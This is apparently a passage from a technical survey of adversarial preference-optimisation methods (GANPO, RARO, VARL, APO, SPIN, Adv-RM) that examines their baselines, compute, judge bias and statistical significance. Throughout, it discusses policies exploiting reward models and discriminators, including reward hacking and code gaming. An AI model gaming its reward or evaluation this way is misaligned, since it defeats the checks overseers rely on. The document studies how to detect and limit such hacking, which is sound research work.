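GAPO, RARO and VARL all need reinforcement learning, because their discriminators read text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, avoid the problem by giving the discriminators numbers instead of text. Their method, GANPO, keeps the DPO loss and the existing preference pairs. The policy and its frozen starting model (the reference) both read the chosen and rejected answers, and the discriminators compare the numbers in each model's last layer. These numbers vary smoothly with the policy's weights, so the gradient can flow straight back. The training loss is

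$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The discriminators treat the reference's representations as real and the policy's as fake. Each gives a representation $h$ a score $C(h)$ and compares it with the average score on the other side. For the reference, the probability of being real is $\sigma\big(C(h_{\text{ref}}) - \bar C_\theta\big)$, where $\bar C_\theta$ is the policy's average. For the policy it is $\sigma\big(C(h_\theta) - \bar C_{\text{ref}}\big)$. The adversarial loss then estimates the divergence

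$$\log 4 + \max_C\Big\{\mathbb{E}\log \sigma\big(C(h_{\text{ref}}) - \bar C_\theta\big) + \mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - \sigma(C(h_\theta) - \bar C_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

As in the original generative adversarial network, the divergence is zero if the two distributions match. If every reference representation scores two points above every policy representation, the divergence is about 1.13. The policy can lower the divergence only by becoming more like the model it started from, so this loss acts as a regulariser. The KL penalty serves the same purpose but compares token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues note that "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share few tokens but mean nearly the same, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter.

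GANPO's full loss also adds a preference signal. It uses one discriminator for chosen answers and another for rejected ones. The discriminator for chosen answers also learns to score the policy's representation of a chosen answer above the reference's representation of a rejected one. It therefore favours features of chosen answers even when the policy and reference are identical, and its gradient pushes the policy further towards them. Because of this extra comparison, the proof that the divergence is zero only for matching models does not apply to the whole loss.

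Jiang and colleagues argue against using a stronger model's representations as the real ones, because they would differ so much from the policy's that the discriminator could separate the two by superficial style. APO has the same source-detection problem. However, using the reference instead means that the policy inherits the reference's faults.

They trained two models on UltraFeedback pairs and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

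| Base method | Gemma2-2B, without → with GANPO | Llama3-8B, without → with GANPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8% → 29.7% | 32.3% → 33.9% |
| SimPO | 36.0% → 36.7% | 48.3% → 50.5% |

Answers stayed about the same length, so the gains don't come from longer text. They are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. On Gemma2-2B with DPO, only a Transformer discriminator, which can read the whole sequence, improved the result. Training with a simpler network scored 27.5%, and training with a fixed penalty on the squared distance between representations scored 27.0%, both slightly below plain DPO. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and two other tests changed by less than half a point.

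GANPO's lead over DPO was larger when Gemma2-2B ran at a higher temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the DPO model's accuracy on IFEval fell by nearly 20 points, while the GANPO model's fell by less. On AlpacaEval prompts, with a strong reward model as the judge, GANPO's lead also widened at temperatures of 1 and above. People often use language models at temperatures near 1, so this may matter more in practice than the gain on the main benchmark.

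Jiang and colleagues also compared the discriminator with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. At a temperature of 1.5, the discriminator's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the stronger reward model, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary one. At 2.0, the correlations were 0.52 and -0.50, respectively. But these results don't show that the discriminator could rank fluent answers, because text sampled at such temperatures is often incoherent, and a discriminator could get a positive correlation just by recognising incoherent text.

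GANPO doesn't sample answers from the policy during training, so its discriminators receive only answers already in the dataset. It can therefore keep the policy near its starting point but can't find new exploits.

### Stabilising the discriminator

A discriminator that is too weak gives noisy rewards, and one that is too strong gives every policy answer nearly the same low score. A discriminator can also forget old exploits. When it learns to penalise one, the policy switches to another. Once the old exploit no longer appears in the training batches, the discriminator stops penalising it and the policy can return to it.

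| Method | Protection against forgetting | Balance between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| GAPO | Original and altered examples in every discriminator step | Warm-up for the discriminator, then alternating updates |
| RARO | Half of the critic's comparisons use stored answers | Tie rewards, and adjustable weights on the two roles |
| VARL | Half of the policy examples come from a random sample of all past passing answers | Twenty warm-up steps, then no update while the discriminator is at least 80% accurate |
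| GANPO | The reference model never changes | Scores relative to the other side's average |

VARL pauses its discriminator to stop it from getting too strong, whereas Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar gave theirs extra updates because it lagged behind. Both adjustments make sense because the right ratio of updates depends on how fast the discriminator learns relative to the generator. VARL's rule has the advantage of responding to the discriminator's measured accuracy. VARL also trains its discriminator only on answers that pass the check, because otherwise the discriminator could score well by spotting obvious mistakes that the check already catches.

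Only Cai and colleagues measured what each safeguard contributed. On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, full RARO reached 41.3% accuracy, with a standard error of about two points. Without stored answers, it reached 35.4%, no better than plain fine-tuning (35.7%). In that run, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted to ties. Accuracy was 35.9% when the critic gave no written reasoning and 36.9% when it judged answers one at a time. Removing the tie option (38.6%) or using separate models for the two roles (39.4%) lowered accuracy less, and the drop with separate models could be due to chance.

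Including the policy's stored past answers in training changes what the discriminator learns. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of the expert's answers, 1% of the policy's current answers and 39% of its past ones. A discriminator trained only on current answers would score the exploit 0.5. If half the policy examples are past answers and half are current, the score falls to $0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) = 0.05$, so the policy isn't rewarded for returning to the exploit. Stored answers can also lower the score of a good habit that the policy once overused and now shows about as often as the expert.

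The discriminator's input can matter as much as the update schedule. When VARL's discriminator received whole stories instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator also relied heavily on length.

None of these measures made training fully stable. In RARO's poetry runs, the rewards of both roles oscillated. The quality of the poems on held-out prompts rose overall but oscillated too. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of this oscillation reflects real differences in poetic taste and how much is harmful instability. They kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Selecting a checkpoint this way requires a trusted measure of quality, even though the training uses only demonstrations.

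## Comparing these methods with standard preference optimisation

Most developers of these methods report that they beat DPO or PPO. But adversarial runs often have other advantages, which may include expert answers, extra GPU time or more careful tuning, and any of these can raise a win rate even without adversarial training.

### Giving both sides the same resources

Suppose a method uses 20,000 human preference pairs and 20,000 expert answers. Comparing it with a baseline that gets only the pairs tests whether the expert answers help. A test of the adversarial game itself must give the baseline the expert answers too, for instance by fine-tuning on them before DPO. In SPIN's comparison, the baseline had the extra information instead, because DPO used GPT-4's judgments and SPIN didn't.

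Comparisons should also match computation. Adv-RM's two rounds used 448 more GPU-hours than conventional training, enough to train 14 more reward models or complete two more policy runs. An ensemble given the same computation would therefore have about 15 members. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with ensembles of reward models, and they tried three weights for the ensemble's disagreement penalty and three amounts of borrowed answers for RRM. Few of the other studies tuned their baselines as carefully.

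Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, in which a judge model labels fresh pairs of the policy's own answers throughout training. The policy's Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons, peaked below 400 with $\beta = 0.1$ and above 1,100 with $\beta = 0.002$. On the usual Elo scale, a 700-point gap means winning about 98% of comparisons. Jiang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for every DPO run in the GANPO experiments. Those runs trained on fixed pairs, so the best value may differ, but a gain of one or two points over an untuned setting is hard to interpret.

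The size of the reward model matters too. When Raychev and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one of the same type, the same policy peaked at 1,719 instead of 1,488. A discriminator larger than the baseline's reward model therefore has an advantage unrelated to adversarial training.

The scale of the rewards is easier to overlook. If one reward model's scores vary twice as much as another's, the same KL penalty constrains the policy only half as strongly. Tamber and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each reward model's scores, using the mean and standard deviation of its scores on the untrained policy's responses.

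The table shows what each of the main methods had to beat, what else it received and who judged the result.

| Method | Main baselines | Extra data | Extra computation | Judge of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO | Rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO with an ordinary reward model | 20,000 expert answers, mostly from GPT-4 | New reward model each round | Two reward models, GPT-4, people |
| SPIN | More fine-tuning; DPO | None; DPO had 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | Four rounds of generation and training | Benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice |
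| Adv-RM | Ordinary reward model, ensembles, RRM | About 1,000 machine-labelled pairs per round; a second reward model | Three times the GPU-hours | Two language models and a reward model |
| Combined training on damaged text | The same reward model without damaged text | Damaged copies of the training answers | Extra loss terms for the reward model | Gemini 3 Flash |
| ARA | PPO, Adv-RM | The Hacker's answers | Training the Hacker and the Auditor | GPT-4, GPT-4o, hidden program tests |
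| APL | DPO, CAPO | Eight rewrites each of 1,024 prompts per round | Thirty rounds, with a trained generator | GPT-4o, on 60 prompts for win rates |
| GAPO | DPO, PPO with a fixed reward model | None; the baselines also had altered prompts | Updates to a small discriminator | A Longformer model, GPT-4o, three people |
| RARO | Fine-tuning, DPO | None beyond the expert answers | Reinforcement learning for both roles | Known answers; GPT-5 for poems |
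| GANPO | DPO, SimPO | None | 4% to 5% more time with DPO, 34% to 50% with SimPO | GPT-4 Turbo |

GANPO costs more with SimPO because it has to bring back the reference model that SimPO does without.

### What APO's fine-tuning control settles

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO) claims gains with the same amount of human preference data. This is accurate, since APO and the plain baselines used the same 20,000 human pairs, but APO's reward model also trained on expert answers that the baselines never used. As a control, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both starting models directly on those answers. Two reward models then scored everything, one trained on the whole HH training set and the other on that set plus WebGPT and GPT4LLM.

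| Training | Alpaca, HH judge | Alpaca, broader judge | Alpaca2, HH judge | Alpaca2, broader judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 1.67 | 2.18 | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| RRHF with APO | 1.54 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 2.30 |
| DPO | 1.84 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 2.45 |
| DPO with APO | 1.92 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.63 |

In the control, fine-tuning on the expert answers alone scored lower than DPO with APO. The paper makes the stronger claim that expert answers help more in APO than in fine-tuning, but plain DPO also beat fine-tuning in all four columns without using any expert answers. RRHF contributed less as a base method than DPO did, and fine-tuning beat RRHF with APO in three of the four columns.

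The main comparison omits the most informative run, which would fine-tune the model on the expert answers and then apply DPO with the ordinary reward model. For Alpaca2, DPO would then start from a model that scores 2.31 on the broader judge instead of 1.27. If the resulting model scored above 2.63, the adversarial game would be an unnecessarily complicated way to use GPT-4's answers.

The two automatic judges are also too similar to the reward models used in training. Like APO's reward models, they started from LLaMA-7B and learned from the HH labellers, so they probably share some errors with the models that the policies trained against. This inflates the scores of all the trained policies, but it needn't favour APO, because the ordinary reward model has the same background. One judge also trained on GPT4LLM, which comes from work on instruction tuning with GPT-4, so it may prefer GPT-4's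 style, which would favour APO. For Alpaca, APO added 24% to DPO's gain according to that judge and only 8% according to the other. For Alpaca2, however, the figures were 16% and 18% respectively, so the evidence for this bias is mixed.

### When a different judge changes the result

Human judges confirmed 83% of Adv-RM's attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while Llama 405B, also used as a judge, confirmed 24%. Adv-RM's lead was large enough that it still had the highest success rate with every judge and every target. The order of the two weaker attacks, TextFooler (which swaps in synonyms) and ordinary over-optimisation, depended on the judge. Each cell shows TextFooler's success rate, then that of over-optimisation.

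| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% / 20% | 56% / 32% | 2% / 14% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% / 24% | 27% / 7% | 1% / 3% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% / 18% | 38% / 23% | 2% / 19% |

DeepSeek-R1 as judge ranks TextFooler above over-optimisation on all three targets, while Llama 405B ranks them the other way round. Human judges saw a difference on one target, and it was within the margin of error. Part of the disagreement may come from counting only verdicts that hold in both answer orders, because a judge that often favours the first answer will then confirm few attacks of any kind. TextFooler's pairs differ by a few words, which makes the verdict more likely to change when the order is swapped.

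A judge should also have no other role in the experiment. Llama-Nemotron 70B supplied the gold reward in Bukharin and colleagues' simulation, served as the second reward model in two of the three attacks on public models, and was one of three judges of the policies trained on real data. The other two judges reduce the risk that the result reflects one model's preferences. But people judged only the attacks, so the claim that Adv-RM produces better policies depends entirely on judgments made by models.

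Tamber and colleagues' comparison is better controlled. They trained both reward models on the same preference data and the policies on the same prompts, then had Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, compare the policies' answers in both orders. Their adversarial training differs from Adv-RM's, so their result supports the general idea behind Adv-RM but is not a replication of Adv-RM itself.

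### How large a difference has to be

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is how far it would typically move with a new set of prompts. In the APO experiment, people judged responses to 100 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. That is as large as the improvement measured with GPT-4 as the judge when APO was added to DPO. Halving the standard error would take 400 prompts.

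GPT-4 judged the whole test set of about 4,700 prompts, which brings the standard error below one point, so the improvement it found is unlikely to be due to chance. But a larger sample doesn't remove GPT-4's possible bias towards APO.

GANPO's gains are small enough for chance to matter. On Gemma2-2B, it raised DPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.76% to 24.17%, a gain of 1.41 points. (Jiang and colleagues describe this gain as length-controlled in their text, but their table gives a length-controlled gain of 1.90 points.) AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each raw win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the two rates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.1 points, well above the raw gain.

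They aren't independent, because both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both and some are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels if researchers compare the models prompt by prompt. Such a paired test uses only the prompts on which the two models get different results. A gain of 1.41 points means that GANPO won about 11 more prompts than DPO. Whether that is convincing depends on how many results changed in total:

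| Prompts with different results | Only GANPO wins | Only DPO wins | Standard error of the gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 0.7 points | 2.0 |
| 101 | 56 | 45 | 1.2 points | 1.1 |
| 289 | 150 | 139 | 2.1 points | 0.6 |

The last row assumes that the two models' results are independent. The gain reaches the usual threshold of about two standard errors only if the models get the same result on 96% of the prompts. That seems unlikely, since both sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, and even two answers from one model can get different verdicts. AlpacaEval grades its verdicts instead of recording simple wins and losses, which changes the exact numbers but not the reasoning. The published win rates can't show whether the gain reaches the threshold, because checking that requires the result for each prompt.

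The other comparisons somewhat strengthen the evidence for GANPO. Its raw win rate rose in all four, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. If GANPO had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen one time in 16. But Jiang and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to compare three discriminators on Gemma2-2B, and their main results come from the best one. The best of three equally good versions beats their average by about 0.85 standard errors by chance, or 1.3 points if the versions' errors are independent. Testing them on the same prompts makes this advantage smaller.

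Tamber and colleagues ran a paired permutation test and corrected for multiple comparisons. The test takes the difference between the two policies' scores on each prompt, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the average is as large as the observed one. It treats the two trained policies as fixed, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result. Bukharin and colleagues addressed that in their simulation by repeating the training with three random seeds.

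### What each measure misses

Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly falls when a reward model overrates a rare exploit, such as answer C in the earlier example. Noisy labels also limit how high this accuracy can go. APO's broader judge, which was trained on all the HH labels and more, agreed with only 73% of the held-out labels.

RewardBench has the same blind spot, and it is no longer a held-out test if developers use it to make development choices. Bukharin and colleagues picked each reward model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score, so the reported scores for both methods are probably a little too high. The 0.7-point difference between them would be about one standard error even on 3,000 pairs.

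Tracking a gold reward over training steps reveals reward hacking. But a reward model that trains the policy more slowly will also appear to delay the hacking, so a longer period before hacking is an improvement only if the peak gold reward is at least as high. The result can also depend on when the researchers stop training. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, the policy trained with a fine-tuned judge reached the higher peak rating, 803 points, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the same judge model before fine-tuning.

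The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This corrects for machine judges' known length bias, but not for other biases, such as a preference for confident wording or bullet points. Like any win rate, it scores each prompt separately, so it can't detect when a model's answers to different prompts resemble one another. For example, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line.

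Human judgement is the closest measure of what preference training is supposed to improve, but it is expensive, so samples tend to be small. Persuasive wrong answers can also mislead the judges, just as they can mislead the people who label preference data.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues (October 2026) tested directly whether the most accurate judge is also the best one to train with. They used pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the preferred one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict these preferences, and it agreed with 79% of the held-out ones. They then used this model as the gold judge, both to label pairs for training smaller judges and to rate the finished policies.

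The smaller judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some were trained with GRPO to generate reasoning before a verdict, and others were trained with supervised fine-tuning to give only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories. But when both types were used to train policies with online DPO, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

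The same reversal occurred between two checkpoints of one reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start of training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step one. This was only one comparison, but it suggests that developers should save several checkpoints of a reward model and try each in a short policy run before choosing one.

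It is less clear that the verdict-only policies write better stories. The gold judge is a verdict-only model from the same family, Qwen3, so it may favour the same kinds of story as the verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and tried another judge, Qwen3-235B, on two of the settings. It preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They call this inconclusive, and it does not settle which policy is better. But the gold judge's Elo gaps in those two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply a win rate of about 75%. The second judge's result is therefore a reason to doubt that the advantage is as large as the gold judge's ratings suggest, although those gaps are also uncertain.

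The study also changed the form of the verdict and the training method at once, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge less useful for training. The mismatch between accuracy and training value is better supported, because earlier studies of ordinary reward models also found it. For adversarial methods, this mismatch means a small gain or loss in a reward model's benchmark accuracy is weak evidence of how well policies trained with it will perform.

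### Open recipes and independent tests

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters from its base version in eight stages: supervised fine-tuning, six stages of reinforcement learning for particular skills, and a final stage of training on a preference reward. Its overview of these stages describes no game between a generator and a discriminator. The main protection it describes against reward hacking is the order of the stages. Stages with rewards that are hard to game, such as checks on mathematics and code, come first. The team considers the preference reward the easiest to game, so that stage comes last, which limits how long the policy can exploit the reward.

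The recipe also uses a simpler method than a prompt generator, which is to filter existing prompts. It drops prompts that the policy already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves, so training concentrates on those it can learn from. This avoids training a second model but can't create new prompts. The preference stage raised the win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 38.6% to 53.0%, so ordinary preference training can still add a lot at the end of a long pipeline. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations, and one recipe can't show how common adversarial methods are.

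SPIN has had the most independent testing, because developers of later methods ran it as a baseline. The table shows how many points it added to the average benchmark score.

| Who ran SPIN | Starting model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN's developers | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 5.0 |
| SPACE's developers | Mistral-7B | 0.9 in the best round, 0.2 after the last |
| TPAW's developers | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 1.3 |
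| TPAW's developers | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 1.0 |
| SGALM's developers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.3 |

Every result shows a gain, but the later gains are at most about a quarter of the original. These aren't exact replications, since the models and some of the benchmarks differ, and developers of rival methods have little incentive to tune SPIN. Still, the results give little reason to expect a five-point gain from SPIN on a newer model.

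The results above for APO, ARA and GANPO come only from the groups that developed them. Adv-RM has had one test by another group. ARA's developers found less code gaming with Adv-RM than with ordinary PPO, which agrees with the original claim that it makes reward models harder to exploit. Outside checks matter because a study's code can contain bugs, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in a well-known study of misled evaluators.

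Some of these experiments would take little compute to repeat. Jiang and colleagues released their code, and training Gemma2-2B takes just over two and a half hours on four A100 GPUs, with or without GANPO. Ten runs with GANPO and ten without would need about 206 GPU-hours in total, slightly less than one conventional run in the Adv-RM experiments, and would show whether the 1.41 points exceed the ordinary variation between runs.
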